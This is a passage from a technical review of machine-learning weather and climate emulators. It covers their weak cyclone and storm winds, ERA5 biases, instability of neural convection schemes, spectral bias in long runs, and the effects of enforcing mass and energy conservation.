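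Global accuracy was a poor guide to performance near storms. Worldwide, GenCast's CRPS was only about 1 percent better than FourCastNet 3's, but around cyclones it was 3 to 5 percent better for most of the first nine days. Even the regional score did not show that GenCast underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did for about the first six days.

The newer models FGN and operational GenCast also underestimated peak winds compared with ECMWF's analyses, while the physical ensemble's average bias stayed below 10 percent. Neither FGN nor GenCast forecasts a single average, so blurring from squared error doesn't fully explain the weak winds.

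Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether wind and pressure were realistically related. Storms with lower pressure generally have stronger winds, so they computed the rank correlation between the lowest pressure and the strongest wind near each storm. It was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the analyses. FGN's result is impressive because its training objective scores each variable at each location separately and never directly rewards matching winds to pressures.

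Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it would stay the same if a model halved every wind speed. Chalumeau and colleagues chose it to separate storm structure from intensity, but a good result does not show whether the forecast winds are the right strength.

### How much of the weakness comes from ERA5

The emulators' training data, ERA5, are a likely cause of the weak tropical winds. *Global kilometre-scale tropical cyclone inner-core vector winds from sparse scalar CYGNSS observations* (2026) compares ERA5 with the standard archive of observed cyclones for 2020 to 2022. For Category 4 and 5 storms, ERA5's peak wind had an RMSE of 40 metres per second. Category 4 begins at 58 metres per second, so an emulator that copied ERA5 perfectly could miss around half the peak wind in such a storm.

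If inherited error is the main problem, correcting it should help a lot. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a small model that leaves the AIFS global forecast unchanged and adjusts only the cyclone's intensity. On storms from 2025, the model cut the intensity error to about a third of its uncorrected size, leaving an average peak-wind error of around 11 knots (less than 6 metres per second). In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, it performed about as well as the official US forecasts.

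In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator on global analyses and a database of past cyclones. In their abstract, they report that it predicted the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 with an average lead-time gain of a day or more over leading operational models.

Better training data and a fairly simple correction therefore removed much of an error that critics might have taken for a failure to extrapolate. But these results are averages over many storms, most of which had precedents, so they don't show how a corrected emulator would perform on a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

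One result does suggest a problem specific to strong storms. In the 2021–2023 comparison, FourCastNet 3's track score got steadily worse as storm category increased, while the score of ECMWF's physical ensemble improved beyond Category 2. GenCast broadly followed the ECMWF ensemble, so the cause isn't common to all emulators.

### Storm Ciarán

Storms outside the tropics provide a way to separate ERA5's faults from the emulators' own. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, by Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, examines forecasts of Storm Ciarán in November 2023 from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of FourCastNet. The forecasts started about two days before the storm peaked:

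| | Lowest pressure (hPa) | Peak surface wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 954 | 34 |
| ERA5 | 954 | 30 |
| Physics-based forecasts | 950–953 | 30–40 |
| Emulators | 951–955 | 25–26 |

The emulators got Storm Ciarán's wind wrong, but they forecast its pressure almost perfectly, even though it was the lowest ever observed in England in November. The lack of a precedent therefore seems not to have mattered for the pressure forecast, perhaps because storms that develop similarly are common in other winter months.

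The emulators' winds were weaker than those in ERA5 itself, and forecasts made with ERA5's own physical model did not have this problem, so ERA5 does not explain the weak winds in this case. The emulators also blurred the sharp temperature contrast along the front that wrapped around the storm's centre, next to the strongest winds.

Charlton-Perez and colleagues' balance check did not explain the weak winds, so they suspect that the slopes and curves of the pressure field were slightly wrong, rather than the wind's response to it.

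Training for an average forecast could cause this sort of blurring, and ECMWF has a partial test because it trains both a single-forecast and an ensemble version of AIFS. *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on storms Éowyn and Amy, which struck in January and October 2025. Both versions captured the tracks and the broad shape of the fronts but smoothed the sharp gradients and weakened the strongest winds, though the ensemble version was more realistic. The training target appears to explain some of the blurring, but two storms are too few to say how much.

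Forecasts can also lose extremes in conditions similar to those in the training data. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Pangu-Weather, FengWu and FuXi on the conditions around ten strong Oklahoma tornadoes. The forecasts lost extreme values and spatial detail as lead time increased, although FuXi overpredicted some measures of heat and moisture. Five of the ten tornadoes occurred from 2013 to 2016, years included in Pangu-Weather's training data.

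### Realistic paths and oversized cores

The largest study of physical structure in emulated cyclones is Weng and Gori's *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones* (2025). They compared Pangu-Weather and Aurora with ERA5 on storms in the North Atlantic and western Pacific from 2020 to 2025. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, the study covered about 200 storms, all outside the models' training periods.

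Aurora and Pangu-Weather both reproduced the storms' paths, forward speed and overall size, and Aurora came closer to ERA5's distribution of intensity. In both emulators, however, the strongest winds were too far from the centre, especially in extreme storms, and the winds satisfied gradient-wind balance less often than in ERA5. Sun and colleagues had found that FourCastNet's cyclones also violated this balance, so the imbalance appears in three emulators with different designs.

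A misplaced ring of wind affects estimates of damage and storm surge, but a track score would not reveal it. The balance check is therefore useful for finding faults in storm structure. Both emulators still forecast tracks well despite the imbalance, and Weng and Gori's published summary doesn't relate the imbalance in a given storm to the error in its intensity.

The results also depend on which physical balance a researcher checks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather's forecast of Typhoon Khanun had a warm core and a realistic relation between temperature and the height of pressure surfaces. The same forecast reproduced the relation between pressure and horizontal wind poorly and lacked the typhoon's strong vertical winds.

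### Whether a physical check gave warning

Pangu-Weather is the clearest case of a physical consistency check pointing to the right kind of fault before a forecast failure. In September 2023, the first version of Bonavita's *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* reported that the model's forecasts lacked small-scale energy and had inconsistent winds and pressures. When Storm Ciarán arrived less than two months later, Pangu-Weather's winds were too weak.

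The model's developers had given an earlier warning in November 2022, when they reported in *Pangu-Weather* (2022) that it heavily underestimated the intensity of tropical cyclones. They found this by looking at storm intensity directly. The physical check added a possible explanation and suggested that the fault would extend beyond the tropics. It could not have helped anyone choose among the four emulators for Ciarán, because their peak winds were within 1 metre per second of one another.

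The evidence is weaker still for the records of 2018 and 2020. HRES scored better than all three emulators on the spectral check by Kasteleyn and colleagues, and it also performed better on records. But the emulators' smoothing got worse with lead time, while HRES's advantage on records shrank. If smoothing were the main cause of the missed records, that advantage would more likely have grown, though HRES's own errors also increase with lead time and may hide some of the effect.

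Chalumeau and colleagues measured both spectra and storm forecasts for the same emulators, so the two can be compared more directly. Among the models trained only on ERA5, FourCastNet 3 matched the reference spectrum more closely than GenCast. It also had the smaller error in peak wind for the first six days, but GenCast had the better tracks. In 2025, GenCast had a more realistic spectrum than FGN, which had too much fine detail, but their wind errors were similar and FGN had the better tracks. The model with the more realistic spectrum therefore had worse tracks in both comparisons and a smaller peak-wind error only in the first.

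## Climate simulations that drift or blow up

Climate simulations run for decades, so an error too small to affect any score on a ten-day forecast can eventually push a simulation into a physically impossible climate or make it crash. Climate scientists ran into this problem in the late 2010s, when they began replacing parts of physics-based climate models with neural networks.

### Networks in place of a convection scheme

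A convection scheme is the parameterisation that estimates how much storm clouds in each grid cell of a climate model heat and moisten the air at each height. Running a small cloud model inside every cell is more faithful but takes much more computation. Researchers can train a neural network on stored output from cloud models and use it in place of the scheme. The network receives the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of air, plus a few quantities such as sunlight, and returns rates of heating and moistening.

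These networks did well on stored data held out from training, often better than conventional schemes. But when researchers coupled them to the rest of a climate model, many simulations crashed within days or weeks.

In a coupled run, the heating that a network produces changes the wind, temperature and humidity, and the altered column becomes the network's next input. Its errors therefore affect its later inputs, which doesn't happen in tests on stored data. *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* (Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues, 2020) describes how an accurate network can fail under these conditions. Storms carry moisture upward, so in stored data humid air at high altitude usually coincides with heavy rain. A network can use that humidity to predict the rain, even though the storm causes the humidity. In a coupled run, a small excess of humidity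 high up may then set off a storm that should not exist.

The trouble gets worse when inputs fall outside the range of the training data, because nothing limits the heating rate a neural network can return. A random forest averages examples from its training data, so its output can't be more extreme than they are. Random forests appear to work better when coupled to a climate model.

### Why a one-step score misses the problem

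Suppose a model advances in six-hour steps and its temperature error e changes at each step according to

e(n + 1) = a e(n) + b

where b is the new error that each step adds and a is the factor by which a step multiplies the existing error. If a is 1.01, an existing error grows about 4-fold in 35 days (140 steps) and about 2 million-fold in a year (1,460 steps). A one-step accuracy test starts from the correct state, so there is no existing error to multiply and the test measures only b. With b = 0.001°C, the results are:

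| Factor a | Error after one step (°C) | After 35 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.30 | about 200,000 |

With a = 0.99 the error levels off, with a = 1.00 it drifts steadily, and with a = 1.01 the model blows up. Even a 35-day forecast would hardly distinguish the three cases, because ordinary weather errors reach several degrees by then.

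Real forecasts are harder to test than this equation suggests, because chaos makes errors grow even in a perfect model, until the forecast is no better than using the weather from a random day in the same season. A stability test therefore has to distinguish errors that will level off from errors that will keep growing.

### Looking for waves that grow

Brenowitz's group wanted to know before coupling whether a network would be stable. They suspected that crashes began with gravity waves, in which air displaced up or down swings back because of its buoyancy. Their method has four steps:

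1. Choose a state of the air column and calculate how much each output of the network changes when each input changes slightly. These numbers form a matrix M.
2. Combine M with simplified equations for air moving in a vertical slice of the atmosphere. Rising motion cools and moistens the air at a given height, the network responds with its own heating and moistening, and buoyancy then speeds up or slows down the motion. Friction damps the motion over about five days.
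3. Assume that the disturbance is a wave, with k equal to 2π divided by the wavelength. The equations become dv/dt = T(k) v, where v lists the humidity, heat and vertical wind at every height, and the matrix T(k) contains M.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ of T(k). Each belongs to a pattern that changes over time as exp(λt). The real part of λ is the pattern's growth rate, and its imaginary part divided by −k is the speed at which the pattern travels.

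A growth rate of 1 per day means that a wave becomes 2.7 times larger each day.

They first applied this to a network trained on a near-global cloud simulation with a 4 km grid. In earlier work by two of the group, the network had crashed a coupled model after six days, and removing the temperature and humidity of the upper atmosphere from its inputs had cured the problem. The new analysis treated the two inputs separately, by setting the corresponding entries of M to zero:

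| Upper-atmosphere inputs kept | Highest speed of a growing wave (m/s) | Coupled run |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 | Not reported |
| Temperature only | 100 | Not reported |
| Neither | 1 | Stable |

The analysis fits both known outcomes, but it was done afterwards, so it explains the crash without having predicted it. The two middle rows are real predictions, but Brenowitz and colleagues did not test them in coupled runs.

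Growth alone would have been a poor criterion, because all four versions had stationary patterns that grew. One in the stable version grew at 0.32 per day, and it may be realistic, since it resembles the way storms cluster in detailed cloud simulations. The group therefore treated growing waves as dangerous only if they travel faster than 5 m/s. It seems to have chosen that threshold using the same networks that the threshold classifies.

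In a harder case, two networks had the same design and were both trained on the output of small cloud models inside a climate model. The first had already run for years in a coupled simulation. The second was trained on larger cloud models than the first and was less carefully tuned. Every run that used it crashed within 2 to 15 days, and removing its upper-atmosphere inputs did not help.

At first the analysis wrongly showed growing waves that travelled at more than 300 m/s, even in the stable network. Both networks' outputs changed erratically when their inputs changed slightly, so the researchers averaged the response over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. The unstable network then had many waves with growth rates of about 1 per day and speeds of 5 to 20 m/s, while the stable one had only a few that grew slowly. However, the base state came from a crash that the researchers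 had already traced back to the place and time where it began, so a developer who hasn't yet seen a crash wouldn't know which state to analyse.

The group made one prediction about coupled runs, which was that averaging the network's output over strongly perturbed inputs should stabilise the climate model. They based this on the fastest growth rate among the travelling waves, which fell from about 1 per day to about 0.001 per day as they increased the perturbations from 1 to 25 percent, with a sharp drop near 16 percent. To test the prediction, they ran the model with the network's output averaged over 128 perturbed copies of the input in every column, using five sizes of perturbation and four starting states for each. No run lasted more than 21 days with perturbations of 15 percent or less, but longer runs became possible at 20 percent.

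This is good evidence that the analysis detects something relevant to stability, although it concerns a single network with different amounts of noise. The agreement is a little surprising because the simplified equations leave out the Earth's rotation, which matters a great deal in the middle latitudes, where this network's crashes began. It is also unclear whether the analysis was needed to identify the unstable network. On stored data, that network produced too much heating and moistening in the humid, unstable air where storms form, so a targeted accuracy test might also have raised suspicion.

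### How well accuracy on stored data predicts a coupled run

Ott, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *A Fortran-Keras Deep Learning Bridge for Scientific Computing*, tested whether a network's accuracy predicts how long it runs in a climate model before crashing. They trained 108 networks with different settings on the same difficult kind of data as the unstable network and coupled each to the climate model. The rank correlation between error on held-out data and the number of steps before a crash was −0.73, so more accurate networks generally lasted longer. The five best ran for the full five years of the test. An earlier published network had lasted 128 half-hour steps, or less than three days.

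Part of this correlation may come from the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, one of the three optimisers used, never lasted beyond 1,000 steps, or about three weeks. Optimiser choice alone had a rank correlation of −0.70 with survival.

Even among the networks that ran for months, most drifted to a wrong climate, often with temperature errors above 10°C. But the network with the lowest error on stored data kept its temperature error below 2°C, so choosing the model by accuracy would have worked well here.

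A much larger experiment gave a more mixed answer. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, trained 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine designs, and coupled every one to a model of an ocean-covered planet for up to a year. Five of the designs show the pattern:

| Design | Heating error on stored data (°C per day) | Runs that lasted a year | Median temperature error in those runs (°C) | Rank correlation of the two errors |
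|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 43% | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Trained on absolute error | 1.91 | 75% | 4.6 | 0.71 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70% | 3.2 | 0.86 |
| No memory | 2.50 | 10% | 4.3 | 0.31 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The three climates were the original, one with the ocean 4°C colder, and one with the ocean 4°C warmer. "Memory" means the network also receives the heating and moistening rates from the previous step.

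Within the standard design, error on stored data predicted very well which surviving runs would have the most accurate climate. It was much less useful for choosing between designs. Training on absolute instead of squared error and removing dropout both reduced the error on stored data, but one change made crashes rarer and the climate less accurate, while the other made crashes more common and the climate more accurate. Training on three climates made no detectable difference to the error on stored data, but it made crashes rarer and the climate more accurate.

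Lin and colleagues also used a harder accuracy test, which measured the networks' error on stored data that included the colder and warmer climates. It generally predicted error in the coupled runs less well than the ordinary test did. The coupled runs took place in the original climate, so this result doesn't show how well the harder test would predict failure in a warmer one.

The experiment also shows that comparing only a few networks can easily mislead. Of all 2,970 networks, the one with the smallest average temperature biases came from a design in which only 17 percent of runs survived. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting the effect of removing dropout would take about 29 networks per design, and that detecting the small effect of leaving ozone out of the inputs would take about 384.

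### Small-scale errors in full emulators

A full emulator has no conventional solver to constrain the large-scale winds. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, ran several published emulators far beyond their intended range. GraphCast, the original FourCastNet and the 1-hour version of Pangu-Weather blew up. The 6-hour and 24-hour versions of Pangu-Weather and a later FourCastNet kept producing maps that looked like weather, but their ten-year averages were wrong. For example, Pangu-Weather had strong average winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero.

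The proposed cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large-scale patterns and neglect fine ones. For a simple network with one hidden layer, the signal that training receives from errors at wavenumber k is roughly proportional to

A(k) exp(−|πk / 2w|)

where A(k) is the size of the remaining error at that scale and w is one of the network's weights. The exponential shrinks as k increases. A(k) is also small for fine detail, because fine detail has so little energy that missing it altogether adds little to the total error. In the simplified atmosphere used for many of the experiments, the smallest scales had about a millionth of the power of the largest. Training therefore practically stops before the network has learned them.

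The neglected scales matter in a rollout because air motions of different sizes interact. An error in the small eddies at the first step alters larger ones at later steps, and after 100 to 200 days the whole circulation can become unrealistic. The 2024 review *Machine learning for climate physics and simulations* also lists spectral bias as a common problem that can cause instability.

The diagnostic checks the model's energy spectrum after a single step. Too much energy at small scales suggests that the run will blow up, while too little suggests that it will stay smooth and bounded but drift to the wrong climate. Pangu-Weather fits this account, since its 1-hour version generates too much small-scale variation and is the version that blew up.

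GraphCast's spectral error stayed about the same throughout the run, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that its blow-up may have some other, unexplored cause. This makes GraphCast a considerable exception to what their abstract calls a "universal causal mechanism". Emulators that stayed bounded had spectral errors too, so finding such an error is not enough to identify the models that will blow up. Spectral bias may also not be the only reason for missing detail, because Subich and colleagues restored much of the detail missing from GraphCast's forecasts by briefly retraining it with a different objective.

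Chattopadhyay's group tested a remedy with three parts. A penalty during training makes the network match the true energy at small scales. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme, a standard numerical method, calculates each time step from four evaluations of the network, which slows the growth of errors. During the simulation, a correction readjusts the last layers of the network every two days to keep the small-scale energy at its average in the training data.

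In the simplified atmosphere, the Runge–Kutta scheme alone slowed error growth for about 30 days, but the forecasts were unphysical by day 60. The penalty alone gave the right energy down to the smallest scales after one step, but errors then grew faster than in the unmodified network. Forecasts that used both also failed by about day 60. The simulation stayed realistic only with the regular correction, in that case for 300,000 days, or about 820 years.

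The network with the penalty alone would have passed a spectral check after one step, yet it failed sooner, so the check would have been falsely reassuring. Enforcing the right spectrum throughout the run prevented the failure, at least in combination with the other two parts. However, the correction assumes that the spectrum never changes. That was approximately true of the simplified atmosphere and of the three ERA5 fields used in the group's ten-year test, but it may not be true of every variable in a warmer climate.

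*LUCIE* (2024) later described a small climate emulator trained with a similar penalty on the rate of change of each field. The penalty reduced the average bias across 100 simulations of 100 years each, which is evidence of a more accurate simulated climate but not of better stability.

### Emulators that run for centuries

Stable long runs are no longer unusual. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports a 1,000-year run of its climate emulator, with the same annual cycle of ocean temperature repeated each year. The run showed no growing errors, and the average climate was nearly identical from one century to the next. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) received simulations of 1978 to 2024 from eight emulators.

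ACE2 is not an especially good weather forecaster, but it doesn't blow up in long rollouts as GraphCast does. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found that ACE2's five-day temperature forecasts were about half a day behind those of a version of ECMWF's physics-based model and about a day and a half behind GraphCast's. In preliminary work by the same group, a different network architecture significantly improved weather forecasts without improving the simulated average climate.

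Anyone who used forecast error to choose between ACE2 and GraphCast for a century-long simulation would have chosen the wrong one. This doesn't show that poor forecasts make a model stable, because the two also differ in design. ACE2 has a coarser grid, conserves dry air and moisture exactly, and receives ocean temperatures from outside the model, which probably helps keep the simulation from drifting. GraphCast's developers designed it for ten-day forecasts.

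Good results on short physical checks do not guarantee stability in long simulations. NeuralGCM, which uses a conventional solver for large-scale winds, did well on most of the ten-day checks by Kasteleyn and colleagues, but about a third of its original 30-year simulations became unstable before the end. Those simulations may have used a different version of the model from the ten-day forecasts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

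### Choosing a network by its long-run climate

During training, developers save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data. They usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out data, but the ACE2 group stopped doing this for its climate emulators. *ACE2-SOM* (2024), which describes a version coupled to a simplified ocean, reports that the quality of the simulated climate typically peaked before the 15th pass, while the training error might still be falling at the 30th.

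After every training pass, the developers therefore ran 24 five-year simulations at three levels of carbon dioxide and kept the checkpoint with the best average climate. They found that this criterion best predicted how well the emulator would simulate conditions it had not seen. One of these was three times the recent level of carbon dioxide, which lies between the doubled and quadrupled levels in the training data. The finding therefore supports using the method for climates within the range of the training data more than for climates outside it.

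The score in these trial runs is still an error score, which measures the difference between the emulator's average climate and the reference and doesn't test any physical law. Unlike an ordinary accuracy benchmark, it requires the emulator to run on its own output for five years first.

Two emulators with similar short-term errors can also differ in their long-run climate. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) describes four copies of ACE2 trained from different random starting weights. All four had similar errors in training and validation, but only three had similar scores in the multi-year simulations.

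One training change raised the one-step error but lowered the error in five-year simulations. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (October 2026), Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues hid up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step, so that the emulator would not depend too much on any one of them. The one-step error rose partly because this made the task harder. In a 46-year simulation, hiding inputs made the averages of 47 of 51 variables more accurate, but only 18 improved without a second change, which altered how the emulator represents temperature. Even with both changes, the total amount of water in the atmosphere drifted further from ERA5 after 2014, in years outside the training data.

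Five-year trials can miss rare failures. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) chose their newest emulator using 24 such trials per pass, then ran it for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, the northward wind in the stratosphere fluctuated and the water there fell almost to zero within a year. The air near the ground then warmed by 1.6°C over about eight years.

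If such shifts happen at random about once in 3,500 simulated years, as these runs suggest, 24 five-year trials have only about a 3 percent chance of including one. Checking stratospheric water during the run would have revealed the problem before most of the surface warming, but an average over five ordinary years would probably have looked normal. Clark and colleagues have not found the cause. They compared versions of the emulator trained with and without a constraint that conserves energy, and the results suggest that the constraint is not the main cause.

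## Models forced to conserve mass and energy

If breaking a conservation law causes emulators to fail, forcing them to obey it should make them more reliable under new conditions. Climate modellers have another reason to enforce these laws. Added carbon dioxide changes the energy balance by on the order of 1 watt per square metre, so a network that creates or destroys that much energy could obscure the effect they are studying.

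### Penalties and exact constraints

Many conservation laws take the form of a linear equation,

c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₚyₚ = b

where the y's are the network's outputs, the c's are fixed numbers and b depends only on the inputs. In a column of air, for example, the water that each layer gains plus the rain that falls must equal the evaporation from the surface.

A soft constraint adds a penalty for breaking the law to the training objective:

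loss = (1 − α) × mean squared error + α × (c₁y₁ + … + cₚyₚ − b)²

With a weight α between 0 and 1, training keeps the violation small on familiar inputs, but nothing guarantees that it stays small on unfamiliar ones.

A hard constraint builds the law into the network. The trained part predicts all the outputs except one, and a fixed final layer calculates the last:

yₚ = (b − c₁y₁ − … − cₚ₋₁yₚ₋₁) / cₚ

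The law then holds to within rounding error, no matter how unusual the input is. Other exact methods have the network predict every output, then adjust all the outputs by adding a correction to each or multiplying them by a common factor.

Suppose that two outputs must sum to 10. The network predicts 3 and 4, and the truth is 8 and 2:

| Correction | Outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4 | 14.5 |
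| Add the same amount to both | 4.5, 5.5 | 12.25 |
| Multiply both by the same factor | 4.29, 5.71 | 13.8 |
| Keep the first, calculate the second | 3, 7 | 25 |
| Keep the second, calculate the first | 6, 4 | 4 |

All four corrections satisfy the law, but none gives the right answer. One makes the error much worse, and the law provides no way to tell which output to trust. Adding the same amount to both outputs is the safest choice, because it can never increase the squared error if the truth obeys the law. Here it reduces the total squared error only from 29 to 24.5, because most of the error cancels out in the sum.

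Real networks have far more outputs than there are conservation laws to constrain them. The convection networks in the next experiment have 218 outputs and satisfy four such laws, so their predictions can still be wrong in 214 independent ways.

### Convection networks in a warmer climate

In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) tried both kinds of constraint on networks that replace a convection scheme. They simulated an ocean-covered planet with a small cloud model inside each grid cell, and trained the networks on three months of output to predict how clouds and radiation heat and moisten the air. The four conservation laws cover energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation. They tested the networks on the same planet with the surface 4°C warmer everywhere, which puts the tropics outside the training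 range.

The table gives the mean squared error and the mean squared violation of the laws, both in W²/m⁴:

| | Error, training climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Violation, training climate | Violation, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Light penalty (α = 0.01) | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Heavy penalty (α = 0.5) | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
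| Exact constraint | 169 | 567 | about 0 | about 0 |

In the warmer climate, the network with the exact constraint had 10 percent less error than the unconstrained network, and the one with the light penalty had 26 percent less. But the constrained networks' errors still roughly tripled, and both networks trained with a penalty for violating the conservation laws did better than the one that satisfied them exactly.

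In the unconstrained network, the violation grew about 650-fold in the warmer climate, while the error grew fourfold. Calculating the violation takes only the network's inputs and outputs, so it could warn of errors in a climate for which nobody knows the correct heating rates. But the warning would come only after the network received inputs from the warmer climate, and it would never come for the network with exact constraints, whose violation was about a billionth of a unit in both climates while its error rose from 169 to 567.

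Conservation violations in the training climate were poor predictors of which of the five models would do best in the warmer climate. Their rank correlation with error in the warmer climate was 0.1, compared with 0.6 for ordinary error in the training climate. Five models are far too few to establish that accuracy is the better predictor, but the result does not support the conservation check.

Beucler and colleagues concluded in 2019 that constraints help networks generalise. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues used much more training data and looked specifically at the tropics of the warmer planet. Networks with soft constraints, hard constraints and no constraints all failed there, with errors that included moistening the air about five times too strongly. The two conclusions are compatible, since a constraint can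 reduce the average error over the planet without making the tropical predictions usable.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) help to explain why in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, the group's fullest account of the method. In the training climate, they report errors of 149 without constraints, 151 with a light penalty and 152 with exact constraints, so enforcing conservation barely reduced accuracy. The exact constraints improved the prediction of the combined heating and moistening that appears in the energy law, but not of its separate parts. The network also made larger errors at whichever height the final layer calculated by subtraction. It therefore conserved the total but divided it incorrectly, as in the example with two numbers.

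### Inputs that look familiar in a warmer climate

The same researchers had more success using physics to change the network's inputs. Air at 80 percent relative humidity contains about 12 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 20°C and about 19 grams at 28°C. A network trained on the cooler air may have no examples as high as 19 grams, even though 80 percent relative humidity is common in its training data.

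Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, rescaled three kinds of input. They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy that a rising plume of air would have. They also divided the heat carried by evaporation by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation, which leaves a quantity that depends mostly on wind. All three rescaled inputs have similar distributions in cold and warm climates, so the inputs for a warm day are much like those the network was trained on.

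They trained networks on an ocean planet 4°C colder than their reference climate and tested them on one 4°C warmer, a jump of 8°C. A second test kept the cold climate but added continents:

| Network | Error, training climate | Error, 8°C warmer | Error with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Raw inputs, regularised | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
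| Rescaled inputs, regularised | 198 | 483 | 224 |

"Regularised" networks use dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques against overfitting.

Some of the increase in error with warming is unavoidable, because even a network trained on raw inputs from the warm planet had an error of 362 there. Dividing the other networks' errors on the warm planet by 362, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues do for rainfall, gives a ratio of 6.0 for raw inputs and 1.2 for rescaled ones, so rescaling removed nearly all the excess error.

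The two networks had similar errors in the training climate, 172 and 169, so an accuracy score there could not have distinguished them. Using that score to decide how long to train would also have led to the wrong choice, because further training on the cold planet made the raw-input network worse on the warm one. Regularisation reduced that network's error with continents but increased it with warming, so it wasn't a reliable remedy.

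Testing on a smaller shift first gave a more useful warning. Beucler and colleagues selected their rescalings by how well networks trained on the cold planet did in the reference climate, which was 4°C warmer. The same rescalings also worked in a climate 8°C warmer than the cold planet. They also recommend comparing the distribution of each input in the two climates before training. This requires a simulation of the warmer climate, and inputs whose individual distributions match may still occur in different combinations.

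Dividing by the saturation deficit works less well over land, where evaporation also depends on soil and plants. In the reverse test, from a planet with continents to one without, rescaling alone raised the error from 247 to 312. All these scores come from stored data, and networks that do well on stored data can still crash a climate model.

Physics helped much more here than in the conservation experiments because it addressed the likely cause of the failure. The network had not been trained on such humid air, and making it conserve energy did not change that.

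### Conservation in a ten-day forecast model

Conservation has clearer benefits in ordinary weather forecasting. In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha and colleagues trained two versions of FuXi on a one-degree grid, one with corrections and one without. After each six-hour step, during both training and forecasting, the corrected version sets negative rain and humidity to zero. It then adjusts humidity in the lower atmosphere to keep the mass of dry air constant, multiplies rainfall everywhere by one factor to close the water budget, and multiplies temperature by another to close the energy budget.

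The corrections reduced the energy imbalance from around 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, to about a ten-millionth of that. Forecast skill improved most for rainfall. For the first two days, the uncorrected version scored about 20 percent worse than ECMWF's physics-based forecast, mainly because it predicted drizzle in places that should have been dry. The corrected version was slightly worse than ECMWF's forecast up to day 3 and 5 to 7 percent better after that.

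Sha and colleagues have a plausible explanation. If a network predicts drizzle over deserts, the global total is too high, and the correction reduces the rain everywhere, including where the prediction was right. This raises the training error, so the network learns not to predict the drizzle.

Other improvements were smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests. According to the conclusion, the corrections improved pressure and temperature forecasts by about 5 percent and humidity forecasts by up to 10 percent. In the detailed results, however, those gains are relative to ECMWF's forecast, and the uncorrected FuXi achieved roughly the same. The corrected version outperformed the uncorrected one after about day 4, by a margin that grew with lead time. For radiation at the top of the atmosphere and heat from the surface, the difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

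None of this tested out-of-distribution performance. The training data ended in 2018 and the forecasts covered all of 2020 and 2021, but the evaluation included no separate scores for record-breaking weather and no tests in a warmer climate.

The dry-air correction might cause errors in a warmer climate. The calculation treats every column of air as extending from 1,000 to 1 hPa, so the combined mass of dry air and water never changes. Keeping the dry air constant therefore keeps the total water constant too. This is a reasonable approximation for ten days, but saturated air contains about 7 percent more vapour for each degree of warming. A long simulation with this constraint would pass its own conservation check but could not moisten as the climate warmed.

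### A closed budget and a worsening network

Three of the four scientists behind the FuXi corrections later found a case in which enforcing conservation concealed a growing fault. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, describe further training of CAMulator, an emulator of a physics-based atmospheric model. Its water correction multiplies predicted rain by

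r = (E − S) / P

where E is global evaporation, S is the increase in atmospheric water and P is the predicted global rainfall. If the network is already in balance, r equals 1.

The training objective scored only the corrected rain. Suppose the budget requires 100 units of rain. A network that predicts 80 has its rain multiplied by 1.25, and one that predicts 40 with the same pattern has it multiplied by 2.5. Both corrected maps are the same and have the same training error, so training does not teach the network to predict the right amount before correction.

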